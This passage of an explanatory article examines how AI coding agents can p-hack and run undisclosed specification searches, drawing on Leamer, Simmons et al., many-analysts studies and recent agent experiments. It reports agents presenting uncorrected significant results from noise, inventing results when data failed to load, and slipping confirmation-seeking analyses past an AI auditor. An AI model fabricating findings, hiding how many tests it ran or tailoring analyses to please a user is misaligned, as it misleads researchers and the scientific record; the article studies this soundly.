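# Automated p-hacking and specification search by AI research assistants

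## What is p-hacking, and how can an AI agent do it?

P-hacking means trying many analyses of the same data and reporting one because it came out statistically significant. Economists and psychologists worried about it long before AI could analyse data. Coding agents can now run these analyses. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, write and run code, look at the output and continue, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. It can finish in minutes an analysis that used to take a person an afternoon, and then start the next one immediately.

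Adam Kucharski describes a small trial of this in *The era of the statisticAIn?*. He made up a dataset on 100 people, with five demographic characteristics and six behavioural indicators, all of them random noise. He then gave it to Claude Code and asked whether it held any interesting patterns. The agent ran all the pairwise correlations and a set of group comparisons, then reported the strongest result, which was that people with more education had fewer leisure activities a month (rank correlation rho = -0.23, p = 0.019). It also drew a graph and suggested that postgraduates departed slightly from the trend because their schedules are more flexible.

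The 0.019 is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no real effect, in this case that education and leisure are unrelated. If they were unrelated, about 19 in every 1,000 samples of this size would show a correlation this strong or stronger. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or lower. A significant result where no real effect exists is a false positive, and at that threshold a test of a nonexistent effect produces one about one time in twenty. But that rate applies to a single test chosen before looking at the data, and Claude Code had run about 25 tests.

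Kucharski told the agent that it had "compared a lot of things". The agent then applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, and got 0.475, far from significant. It also withdrew a comparison between people with no formal education and people with undergraduate degrees (p = 0.007), because it had picked those two groups after seeing that they were furthest apart.

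In a new session on the same data, the agent found instead that women reported 12.4 leisure activities a month and men 5.8 (p = 0.0001), and it explained why this and two other patterns mattered. The p-value is oddly low for noise. Even multiplied by 25 it is only 0.0025, so this result would have survived the correction that eliminated the education finding. The earlier session reported nothing nearly as strong from the same noise, which suggests that the new one used a different kind of test, perhaps one that fitted the data badly. Kucharski doesn't say how many comparisons the new session made, so the cause remains uncertain.

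He concludes that tools like Claude Code are valuable for drafting code and plots if the user already knows which analysis to run and how to check it, but that a user who does not may just get a flawed result faster. Two sessions by one person cannot show how often agents behave like this.

### Older names for the problem

A specification is one complete set of analysis choices: outcome, sample, control variables, model and standard errors. In a specification search, the researcher runs many specifications on the same data before deciding which to report. The economist Edward Leamer wrote about this practice in his 1978 book *Specification Searches*. In *Who Inspired the Leamer-Rosenthal Prizes?*, he traces his interest to the University of Michigan between 1967 and 1970. Faculty there did the "dirty work" of building a macroeconomic model in the basement, then climbed to the top floor to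 teach a theory that assumes the model is known before the data arrive. *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (Leamer, 1983) describes researchers who fit "many, perhaps thousands" of models and report the ones that please them. Leamer allowed that they often mean well, but the search still invalidates the traditional theory of inference.

Leamer also noticed that researchers try more specifications when each one takes less work. Each advance from desk calculators to punch cards to personal computers made it easier to compute a new estimate from an old dataset, and most of the extra estimates stayed unreported on researchers' hard drives. Coding agents reduce the work of computing each estimate further.

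In psychology, the standard reference is *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), which describes "researcher degrees of freedom", the defensible choices that a research question leaves open to the analyst. For example, Simmons and colleagues looked at how roughly 30 journal articles handled reaction times. Most researchers excluded responses for being "too fast", but some defined that as the fastest 2.5%, while others used a cutoff of 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, or another rule. None of these rules is wrong, so an analyst can justify whichever one produces the result they want.

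They then simulated experiments with no real effect, 15,000 for each scenario, starting with two groups of 20 observations. An analyst who could choose between two correlated outcome measures, or average them, found a significant result in 9.5% of the samples. The rate was 7.7% for an analyst who could add ten more observations per group if the first test wasn't significant, 11.7% for one who could choose whether and how to control for gender, and 12.6% for one who could drop one of three experimental conditions. An analyst who used all four options got a false positive 60.7% of the time.

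To show that this works on real people, Simmons and colleagues played songs to students. Those who heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" by The Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by their own birth dates, than those who heard an instrumental track (p = 0.040). The short report of this study contained no false statements, but it left out a third song, many other measures, and the fact that the researchers had checked for significance after every ten or so participants. It also left out that the result depended on controlling for the age of each participant's father. Without that control, p was 0.33.

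Simmons and colleagues attribute such results to ambiguous choices and the researcher's desire for a significant result, rather than to malice. They argue that people are good at persuading themselves that the convenient choice was also the right one. P-hacking, then, is a specification search or similar choice among analyses that is guided by significance and not fully disclosed. Claude Code's first answer to Kucharski is a borderline case. Claude Code mentioned that it had compared all the pairs, but it didn't say how many tests it had run, and it presented an uncorrected p-value as a finding.

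Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, thought that terms like "fishing" and "p-hacking" had done some harm, because researchers who ran only one test assume they are safe from the problem. Let *y* be the data, *T* the test, and φ the analyst's choices about exclusions, coding and controls. Under preregistration, the researcher records the hypotheses and analysis plan, with a time stamp, before seeing results, so φ does not depend on the data and the test is *T*(*y*; φ). A researcher who fishes computes *T*(*y*; φ₁), *T*(*y*; φ₂) and so on, and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken believed that most researchers instead run a single test, *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently.

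Suppose a researcher's theory is that Democrats and Republicans do better or worse on a maths question depending on whether it concerns health care or the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men may be more ideological. If it appears only among women, the explanation can be that women may be more sensitive to context. Either way, the researcher runs one reasonable test and can truthfully deny having searched through many. The p-value is still wrong because it depends on what would happen across other possible datasets, where the researcher would have tested something else. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, made this point in response to the American Statistical Association, which had asked researchers to disclose how many analyses they ran, and which ones. Gelman agreed with the request but thought it insufficient,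 because a valid p-value also requires knowing what the researcher would have run on other data. Nobody can observe that for a human analyst, but one can at least try to for an AI agent by running it again on altered data.

A related practice is HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known. Kerr (1998) coined the term in *HARKing* for presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had preceded them. How much harm this does is disputed, and Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, contests the twelve potential harms Kerr listed. An AI agent can explain a result after the fact with little effort. When Claude Code found that more screen time went with fewer steps among the young and more steps among the old, it immediately suggested that screen use may be a sign of general engagement in older adults. It never claimed to have predicted the pattern, so this was not HARKing,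 but it would become HARKing if a user put the explanation in a paper's introduction as though it had been the hypothesis all along.

### What a coding agent does during an analysis

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes a typical session. A researcher who wants to know how the minimum wage affects employment puts the datasets in a folder, starts the agent and states the question. The instructions may name an exact statistical design or be little more than "find me something interesting". The agent inspects the data, writes code, runs preliminary analyses, revises them and chooses an estimate to report. Running the analysis is no longer much of an obstacle. Pepinsky (2026), who is wary of using language models for literature reviews, reports in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* that Claude Code can successfully produce a regression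 and plots from a file of survey data when asked.

An AI agent has often seen the data and some results by the time it commits to an analysis. Suppose it considers teenagers and adults, sees a larger change in employment among teenagers, and reports on teenagers. The p-value can be misleading even if the agent describes that analysis accurately and codes it correctly. For an analysis *q* that somebody fixed in advance, a valid p-value *p* satisfies Pr(*p* ≤ α) ≤ α whenever the null hypothesis is true, where α is the cut-off, usually 0.05. If the agent picked *q* after looking at the data, the relevant probability is Pr(*p* ≤ α | the agent picked *q*), which can exceed α. Gunsilius and colleagues stress that revising an analysis in the light of its own output is enough to cause this, even if the agent isn't deliberately looking for favourable results.

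Many of the choices are too small for a user to notice. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce published estimates on immigration and support for social policy. In some conditions the agents did not have the original code, so they had to decide how to treat the value 999,996, which stood for "no answer" in an income variable. They also had to decide how to fill in self-employment for people outside the labour force, how to fit the education codes of two survey waves into three categories, and which country to omit as the baseline for comparison. The publication and its supplement did not specify any of these choices. Different runs made different defensible choices, and the number of respondents analysed for a given outcome varied by up to about 1,000.

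All of those belong to what Alizadeh and colleagues call the design layer, the choices that produce the estimates. They place a verdict layer above it, where the agent turns the estimates into a conclusion. The rule for this might be that the hypothesis counts as supported if four of six estimates are negative and significant. An agent that softens or skips the rule can change its verdict without changing any estimate.

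An agent has the same latitude in how it summarizes results. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a post on Gelman's blog, Jessica describes asking Claude Code to reproduce one of her studies and then vary the key decisions, with very little advice on how. The agent chose the variations itself, mostly different random effects and interactions in the model, and at first it looked only at aggregate effects, although her hypotheses concerned specific experimental conditions. It finally reported how often the result was significant across the variants. She objects that this frequency has no clear meaning because the variants are not random draws from anything. A reader could easily mistake it for a measure of how solid the finding is.

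### Who steers the choice

The user, the agent or the journals may cause a false positive in an agent's output, and fixing one of these causes will do little about the others. We therefore need to distinguish four cases.

In directed search, a researcher asks the agent for a particular result, either by telling it to try specifications until one supports the hypothesis or by rejecting each null result and requesting another version. The agent does the searching, and experiments can test whether it complies, refuses, or complies and discloses that it did. Gunsilius and colleagues exclude the back-and-forth version from their analysis because it adds a human's selection to the agent's, and nobody can reset the human and start again.

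In unasked selection, the prompt leaves the analysis open and nobody demands significance, but the agent is still more likely to settle on an analysis when its result looks favourable. Kucharski's trial roughly fits this description, although asking for interesting patterns partly invites a search. Much of the evidence is similarly hard to classify as requested or unasked, so the exact wording of a prompt matters a good deal in interpreting it.

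Language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to give the answer their user seems to want. If a user mentions a belief in passing, an agent might favor that belief when it chooses specifications or draws conclusions, even if the user never asked it to search for supporting results. An agent could well ignore such a hint but follow an explicit instruction. Alizadeh and colleagues tested the two separately, with one prompt that supplied a researcher's anti-immigration views and another that told the agent to select supportive results.

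Selective publication can distort the literature even if every agent behaves perfectly. Suppose twenty research groups each test one preregistered hypothesis, and all twenty hypotheses are false. On average, one group gets a significant result and writes it up, while the other nineteen move on to something else. Simmons and colleagues conceded that their disclosure rules could not catch this "file-drawer problem", since each published paper would comply with them. The log of any single agent session would not reveal it either. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) extends the concern to agents, warning that they can produce publishable claims from observational data faster than science can verify them.

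### The same search in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers face it too, usually with a benchmark score in place of the p-value. When they train a model, they have to set hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. The seed, a number that starts the random-number generator, also changes the result slightly. With language models, the wording of the prompt affects the result too. The counterpart of a specification is the configuration: the prompt, model version, temperature (how random the output is), seed, output parser and scoring rule.

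A developer who tries forty configurations on one test set and reports the highest score has selected partly on luck, so some of the lead will disappear on new questions. The standard protection is to tune on one part of the data and keep another for a final test, but this protection weakens each time someone looks at the final test results and goes back to make adjustments. If a paper reports only the best score, without the number of attempts or the spread of scores across random seeds, readers can't estimate how much of it is due to luck.

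Both kinds of search can occur in the same study when a social scientist uses a language model to label thousands of texts and then runs a regression on the labels. Each candidate prompt produces slightly different labels, and so a different p-value.

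## How many false findings does cheap analysis produce?

An analyst who runs several tests on data with no real effect has several chances of getting a p-value below 0.05. Each test has a 95% chance of missing significance, so if *k* tests are independent, they all miss with probability 0.95ᵏ, and the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. This chance is 9.75% for two tests. It would be 72% for the 25 or so tests that Claude Code ran on Kucharski's random data, although those tests shared variables and so weren't fully independent.

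| Independent tests (*k*) | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number of false positives | Average of the smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 99% | 5 | 0.0099 |

The average number of false positives in *k* tests is 0.05 × *k*. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), a study of software that rewrites prompts automatically, gives the example of 60 tests, which produce about three false positives by chance.

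A p-hacker reports the smallest p-value. When there is no effect, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the p-values from *k* independent tests all exceed *x* with probability (1 − *x*)ᵏ. The average smallest p-value is the integral of this probability from *x* = 0 to 1, which is 1/(*k* + 1). For 100 independent tests on noise, that average is about 0.01, which looks much more convincing than 0.049.

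An analyst who stops at the first significant result needs 1/0.05 = 20 tests on average. More than half of these searches end within 14 tests, but a few long ones raise the average.

An agent can raise the false positive rate without computing a second p-value, just by being more willing to drop an analysis when it looks disappointing. Gunsilius and colleagues consider an agent that reports its first analysis with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the p-value of that analysis, and otherwise switches to another. When it reports the first analysis, a nominal 5% test gives a false positive 9.75% of the time. This is the same rate as for an analyst who runs two independent tests and reports the smaller p-value, because that analyst also keeps the first test with probability 1 − *p*.

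### Specifications on the same data overlap

Real specifications are rarely independent. Two regressions that differ by one control variable use the same people and mostly the same numbers, so if one is significant by luck, the other probably is too. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) accounts for this by replacing *k* with an effective number of independent analyses, written here as *m*. Ignoring the paper's term for leaked data, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵐ.

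An experiment might measure two outcomes, such as how much people like a product and how much they would pay for it. If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, testing both leaves the false positive rate at 5%. If they are uncorrelated, the rate is 9.75%. At a correlation of 0.5 it is about 9.1%, so even a substantial correlation lowers the rate only slightly. The 9.5% that Simmons and colleagues found includes a third test, on the average of the two outcomes. Three independent tests would have given 14.3%. Solving 1 − 0.95ᵐ = 0.095 gives *m* = 1.9, so the three tests raised the false positive rate about as much as two independent tests would.

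The same calculation works for the simulated analyst with the 60.7% false positive rate. Combining three choices of outcome, two sample sizes, three treatments of gender and four choices of conditions gives 72 analyses. If they were independent, the false positive rate would be 97.5%. A rate of 60.7% is what about 18 independent analyses would produce, so *m* is about 18, a quarter of the number of analyses run. That ratio is specific to this simulation. Changing the outcome or the sample usually adds more to *m* than changing the formula for the standard errors.

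Kamitani and Shirakawa use the false positive rate to calculate how much a convincing result should change a reader's mind. Suppose half of all tested hypotheses are true. If each gets one planned test that detects a real effect 90% of the time, a significant result is 18 times as likely when the effect is real as when it is not (0.90 versus 0.05), and about one significant finding in 19 is false. After a search with *m* = 20, a significant result appears 64% of the time even without an effect, so it can be at most 1.6 times as likely when the effect is real. At least 39% of significant findings are then false. A better graph or a more fluent explanation adds no evidence, because the agent produces both from the same data.

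### Selection exaggerates real effects too

Suppose a training course raises wages by 2%, and a study of it has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of two percentage points. The estimate has to exceed 3.92% to count as a statistically significant increase. Only about 17% of such studies would produce an estimate that high, and those estimates would average 5%, two and a half times the true effect. A researcher who planned a replication around that 5% would recruit about a sixth of the participants needed.

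Choosing the largest estimate from a search also tends to exaggerate the size of a real effect. The largest of ten independent estimates of the same 2% effect would average 5.1%. If the estimates had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the largest would still average 4.2%. Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, warn that opportunistic choices may inflate effect sizes as well as produce false positives.

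### Checking an experiment until it works

An analyst can also keep the specification fixed but repeat the test as data come in and stop once the result is significant, which is called optional stopping. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who starts with ten observations per group, tests again after each additional one and gives up at 50. When there was no real effect, this researcher still got a significant result 22.1% of the time. Testing after every 20 additional observations reduced the rate to 12.7%, and starting with 20 per group while testing after each new one gave 16.3%.

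The researcher in the worst case runs up to 41 tests, which would give a false positive rate of 88% if they were independent. But successive tests share nearly all their data, so the rate is about what five independent tests would give. The limit of 50 also greatly reduces the rate, since a researcher who can keep collecting data forever will eventually get a significant result even if there is no effect.

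Simmons et al. had heard from many colleagues that stopping data collection this way was practically harmless, and they cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to it. They also show a simulated experiment that loses its significance as more data arrive, contrary to the common belief that a significant result in a small sample would surely hold in a larger one. An agent that monitors an online experiment could easily test for significance every hour, and its user might not think of this as p-hacking.

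### The price of a false positive

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether a stated belief sways an agent's conclusions. They had Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, fit 100 statistical models to a dataset in ten rounds of ten, revising its approach after each round. One run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or about nine seconds and under two cents per model.

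If the specifications were independent and the data were noise, it would take an average of 20 specifications to get the first false positive. The table compares the agent with an analyst paid $50 an hour. The wage and the analyst's times are assumptions. In each case, the data are ready to use.

| Who runs the search | Time per specification | Cost per specification | Expected cost of the first false positive |
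|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 9 seconds | $0.017 | $0.34 (3 minutes) |
| Analyst who changes a line and reruns the code | 2 minutes | $1.67 | $33 (40 minutes) |
| Analyst who plans and codes a new analysis | 30 minutes | $25 | $500 (10 hours) |

Correlation between models raises the cost of a false positive, whoever runs the models. If 100 models are worth only 25 independent tests, as in the simulation above, 72% of agent runs on noise will contain a false positive, at a cost of about $2.30 per false positive. This figure also omits the user's time, which matters more. Half an hour preparing the data and reading the output costs $25 at the same wage, many times more than the agent, so cheaper agents would hardly change the total.

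Fitting a regression took almost no time even before agents existed, and anyone who could write a loop could run thousands overnight. In some experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues, the agent took up to 157,000 times longer to choose an analysis than to run the code for it. Agents save researchers the work of thinking up varied specifications, coding them and justifying each one. As Miao and colleagues point out, this work used to require time, coding skill and statistical expertise, and agents reduce the need for all three.

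Coding agents help less when a researcher needs new data, because they can't supply more participants. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) distinguishes "fast" p-hacking, in which the researcher draws a fresh, independent estimate each time, from "slow" p-hacking, in which the researcher shifts an existing estimate or its standard error. In its model, each fresh draw is more burdensome than the last, because experiment sites and participants are scarce and a reputation for p-hacking is damaging. Agents do make it easy to reanalyse existing data, where the overlap between specifications slows the search for a significant result but rarely stops it.

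Cheap analysis also weakens stricter thresholds. *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, dyb's summary of a working paper by Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres, makes the general point that "every evidence norm is secretly a cost norm." Reaching p < 0.005 by luck takes 200 independent tests on average, which would take the slower analyst 100 hours and cost $5,000. The agent could run them in half an hour for $3.36.

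### Did effort ever protect against this?

The effort analysis used to take was arguably useful. An analyst who needed a day to set up a method had good reason to ask first whether it suited the question, and usually learned enough while setting it up to recognise a strange result. An agent can run a method its user has never heard of, and the user may not know what results to expect.

A short search by hand never took much effort, and it accounts for much of the increase in false positives. Going from one independent test to five raises the false positive rate from 5% to 23%. A psychologist with 2011 software could easily have tried the options behind the 60.7% rate, and 21.5% of those simulated samples had a p-value below 0.01.

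Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) objects that the 60.7% figure assumes massive p-hacking, with four questionable practices combined in every study, and so can't show that a little p-hacking fills journals with false positives. That criticism of the figure is fair, but an analyst who used only two of the practices, choosing between outcomes and adding participants once, still had a false-positive rate of 14.4%, nearly three times the nominal 5%. The objection is also weaker for AI agents, which can try every combination in a few minutes.

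A determined p-hacker thus gains relatively little from an agent, because they could already get a significant result without one. Agents probably make more difference to researchers who used to stop after two or three specifications because the fourth was tedious. It is harder to establish whether the effort made people think first, and simulations cannot settle it. Careful thought also doesn't rule out the forking paths that Gelman and Loken described.

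Searching widely can also be useful. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, independent searches by AI agents found forecast combinations that beat the original study's benchmarks. A log of each search and a final evaluation on held-out data helped separate robust improvements from lucky ones.

### Correcting for the number of tests

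The Bonferroni correction, which eliminated Claude Code's finding about education and leisure, amounts to lowering the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.05/*k*, where *k* is the number of tests. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so *k* tests at 0.05/*k* have at most a 5% chance of producing any false positive. This is true however the tests are correlated, although the correction is stricter than necessary when they overlap heavily.

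The Bonferroni correction also makes real effects harder to find. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 0.05 cut-off has only a 25% chance at 0.0005, the cut-off for 100 tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results, rather than the chance of having any.

Some dispute that hidden tests affect the error rate of the reported one. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) argues that they do under one philosophy of significance testing, but not under another, which it calls the formal inference approach. The answer depends largely on whether the 5% error rate is meant to describe a single test or the practice of choosing which test to report. A single test of a given hypothesis has the same error rate whether or not someone ran another test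 and hid it. Running two tests and reporting whichever one succeeds has a higher error rate, which is more relevant to a reader who sees only the successes.

The correction works only if *k* counts every test that was run. An author who disclosed only two of Claude Code's 25 tests would double its p-value of 0.019 to 0.038 and could still call the result significant, and readers could not tell from the paper that the other 23 tests had been left out.

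Even an honest author may not know *k*. An agent that compares the averages of ten groups and tests only the largest gap has computed one p-value, but it chose from 45 pairs. An agent in a new session may have no record of the previous session, or of what a colleague tried on the same file last week. Simmons and colleagues rejected Bonferroni-style corrections partly because it is unclear which choices, and how many, contributed to a finding. They added that without an explicit rule, the correction would give researchers another choice to exploit.

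Gunsilius and colleagues found that when agents corrected their own results, the corrections did not restore the nominal error rate, because the set of analyses they corrected for itself depended on the data.

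## How far do results differ when many agents analyse the same data?

A p-hacker can only choose among the results that defensible analyses produce. If every reasonable specification gave nearly the same estimate, it would hardly matter who chose. To measure how much results vary, researchers run many-analysts studies, in which independent teams, all human until recently, test the same hypothesis on the same data.

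### What happens when people do it

The best-known example is *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), in which 29 teams analysed the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of four European countries and the 3,147 referees they had played under. Each team decided how to allow for some referees being stricter than others, whether to treat red cards as independent events, and whether to control for variables such as a player's position. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

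The teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89 to one of 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that skin tone made no difference, and 2.93 means the odds of a red card were almost three times as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest. Twenty teams found a significant positive effect and nine found no significant relationship. Differences in expertise or prior beliefs did not readily explain the disagreement, and peer ratings of the quality of each analysis did not account for it.

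In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, the question that Alizadeh and colleagues later gave to Claude Code and Codex. The teams' estimates ran from large negative effects to large positive ones. Breznau and colleagues recorded every step of each team's work and expected this to explain far more of the variation than earlier studies had, but the teams' design choices explained very little of it. The teams were under no pressure to find a particular result, so this much disagreement can arise without any p-hacking.

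Some of the teams' results may differ without contradicting each other. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the teams were testing several hypotheses, because the data contained at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, from pensions to housing. Immigration could reduce support for one policy and not for another, so two teams with opposite results could both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that look suitable for testing it.

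Their answer is convincing about p-hacking, since an author who wants a particular result can choose among outcomes as well as models. But Engzell's objection means the study doesn't measure how much analysts would disagree about a single, precisely defined quantity.

### AI analysts with a fixed target

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) replaced the human teams with AI agents and did fix the quantity to be estimated. For the soccer data, each agent had to estimate the adjusted difference in the risk of a red card, but could choose how to clean the data, which control variables to include and which model to fit. The study also used two other datasets. One came from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, with the hypothesis that AI increases the time needed to complete a task. The other was a long-running survey of American voters, with the hypothesis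 that people who watch more national TV news have policy positions that fit their stated ideology more closely. The agents ran on four models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3.

In pilot runs, some agents couldn't open the data but still wrote confident reports with invented results, and others recited the published soccer findings from memory. So Bertran and colleagues had an AI auditor read the full transcript of every run. They kept a run only if the auditor found no more than minor issues and the report included an estimate, a confidence interval, a p-value and a verdict. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

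The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. Its analyses had the lowest rejection rate, 18%, compared with a high of 48% for Qwen3 Coder. Favouritism might account for part of this gap, but many of the Qwen failures were obvious, such as truncated reports and misidentified variables. Two of the researchers checked a sample of runs by hand and found no major disagreements with the auditor.

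Results still varied widely among the runs that passed. In all three datasets, some runs supported the hypothesis and others did not. In the TV news data, the estimates ranged from negative to positive. The agents differed in how many control variables they included, which regression method they used and how they combined election years. They also calculated standard errors in different ways, which changes the p-value but not the estimate. In the programming trial, the agents differed in how they handled zeros and modelled differences between developers.

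A written specification reduced the variation. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and let them deviate for good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, and the remaining differences came from choices the original report had not specified.

They also varied the instructions. The neutral version asked for a rigorous, transparent analysis. A sceptical version added that the hypothesis was probably false, and an enthusiastic version added that it was probably true. Two confirmation-seeking versions told the agent to search exhaustively for specifications and present the defensible one that most supported the hypothesis. The stronger of these also told the agent not to mention the search.

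Agents with the strongest confirmation-seeking prompt supported the hypothesis far more often than sceptical agents did, even among the runs that passed the audit. The gap was 34 percentage points for TV news and 66 for the programming trial. These gaps are between sceptical agents and agents told to search for confirmation, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a milder expectation. Switching models also changed how often agents supported a hypothesis.

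The choices that produced the gap would look routine in a methods section. With the voter survey, sceptical agents mostly used the survey weights, which correct for how people were sampled, while confirmation-seeking agents tended to run unweighted regressions. In the programming trial, confirmation-seeking agents removed outliers much more often. With the soccer data, sceptical agents often clustered standard errors by player. This accounts for the dependence between repeated observations of the same player and usually makes significance harder to reach.

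The auditor rejected over half of the confirmation-seeking runs, compared with 23% of the neutral ones. Over 40% of the confirmation-seeking runs still passed, even though the auditor had a transcript of everything the agent did, which a journal referee normally doesn't get.

### Do agents vary less than people?

Bertran and colleagues had no human teams working under the same rules, so their results can't settle this. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) make a direct comparison in *AI “Errors”*. In an earlier project, 164 human teams tested six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock index futures. Each hypothesis was that some quantity, such as the share of trading done on behalf of clients, had not changed over time, and each team had to estimate that quantity's average change per year. Huang and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-5.2 and collected 158 complete sets of answers.

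The table compares the estimates, in percent per year. The "middle 80%" is the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The realised spread is roughly the profit traders make when others accept their standing offers. A market order is an order to trade immediately at the best available price.

| Quantity | Median, AI | Median, human | Middle 80%, AI | Middle 80%, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
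| Market efficiency | -0.2 | -1.1 | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Realised spread | -0.2 | 0.0 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Clients' share of volume | -3.7 | -3.3 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Clients' realised spread | -0.8 | 0.1 | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.5 | 0.0 | 120.2 | 2.5 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 248.5 |

By this measure, the agents' estimates varied less than the human teams' did on five of the six hypotheses. Most of the difference comes from extreme estimates, such as one human team's report that clients' realised spread had changed by about minus 6.3 million percent a year. Within the middle half of the estimates, the agents were closer together than the human teams on only three hypotheses.

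The exception, clients' use of market orders, may reflect a coding error rather than a difference of opinion. The field that identifies market orders only became available in November 2009, after the data begin, so an agent that counted the missing entries as "not a market order" would have found an enormous increase. Huang and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but when they recalculated each result using the nearest analysis on a standard list, the width for the agents fell from 120.2 to 0.5.

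The agents were most uniform in how they cleaned the data and measured change. On market efficiency, none of the 158 runs removed or capped outliers, while 34% of human teams did. None dropped the opening and closing periods of the trading day, while 24% of human teams did. Every run fitted a straight line through the measure over time, but only 36% of human teams did that, and 58% averaged the relative change from one period to the next. Only 1% of runs used daily data, compared with 32% of human teams. But when measuring clients' share of volume, the agents split almost evenly between counting euros and counting contracts, while 70% of human teams counted contracts.

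Some of this uniformity probably comes from the setup. An agreement with the exchange prevented Huang and colleagues from giving the data to the model, so it saw only ten sample lines and any error messages from its code. An analyst who can't look at the data is unlikely to notice an outlier. The prompt also told the agent to process the files month by month, which may help explain why 82% of runs used monthly data for clients' share of volume, compared with 21% of human teams.

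Huang and colleagues argue that OpenAI's reasoning models share a stable empirical style, but their figures support this only in part. They also tested o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 on market efficiency. Subtracting the GPT-5.2 runs from the pooled total leaves 462 runs by the three older models. About 62% of these fitted a straight line and 37% averaged relative changes, which is much closer to the human mix. But none of the 462 runs treated outliers, so not cleaning the data does seem to be a shared trait.

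Results that vary less are not necessarily more accurate. In the recalculated results, the median agent had market efficiency rising by 3.5% a year and the median human team had it falling by 4.8%. The main reason for the gap was whether analysts fitted a straight line or used relative changes. Poor work by the human teams does not explain it, because the eight teams with the best credentials, code and peer reviews had a median fall of 4.5%. The human majority isn't necessarily right either, because averaging daily relative changes and compounding them over a year biases the estimate downwards, which the agents avoided. Huang and colleagues call any departure from the human distribution an "AI error" but take no position on which side is correct.

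A single model with a single prompt tends to produce fewer extreme results than a crowd of researchers, while changing the prompt or the model adds variation. The 158 runs of GPT-5.2 should therefore not be counted as 158 independent analyses. They agreed almost perfectly on clients' share of volume, partly because they tended to make the same choices. A p-hacker who only reruns one agent may find little to choose from, and would get more varied results by changing the instructions.

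### An estimate of uncertainty or a menu

Bertran and colleagues propose that researchers treat the whole distribution of results as the finding. The 29 soccer estimates together show that most analysts found a positive association and that its size depends heavily on the method. A reader who saw only the estimate of 2.93, or only one of the nine null results, would learn neither of these things. Each of those analyses might hold up if someone checked it, but reporting it alone would still mislead the reader.

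A few analyses are enough to give someone a choice of conclusions. Someone who commissioned five of the 29 teams in the soccer study at random would have had an 87% chance of getting at least one significant result and at least one null result. A user working with agents can easily select a conclusion by accident, by rerunning an analysis because the first answer looked odd and stopping when the answer looks right.

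Publishing every result would prevent that, but all the runs use the same data, so an unrepresentative sample can push every estimate off in the same direction. The variation between analyses is therefore additional to the ordinary standard error and can't replace it. Jessica's objection to Claude Code's count of significant variants also applies to the share of runs that support a hypothesis, because if 80% of agents make the same questionable choice, 80% of the results will reflect it.

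A researcher who wants a favourable distribution of results can also try several prompts, models or auditors and publish the set of runs that looks best. This is p-hacking applied to a distribution instead of a p-value. Bertran and colleagues concede that any definition of a reasonable analysis depends on the standards one adopts, and statistical methods that turn the spread of results into a test need such a definition too. Showing all the runs represents the uncertainty honestly only if the researcher chose the models, prompts and quality filter before seeing any results, or discloses every combination they tried.

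## Do agents p-hack when a researcher asks or presses them to?

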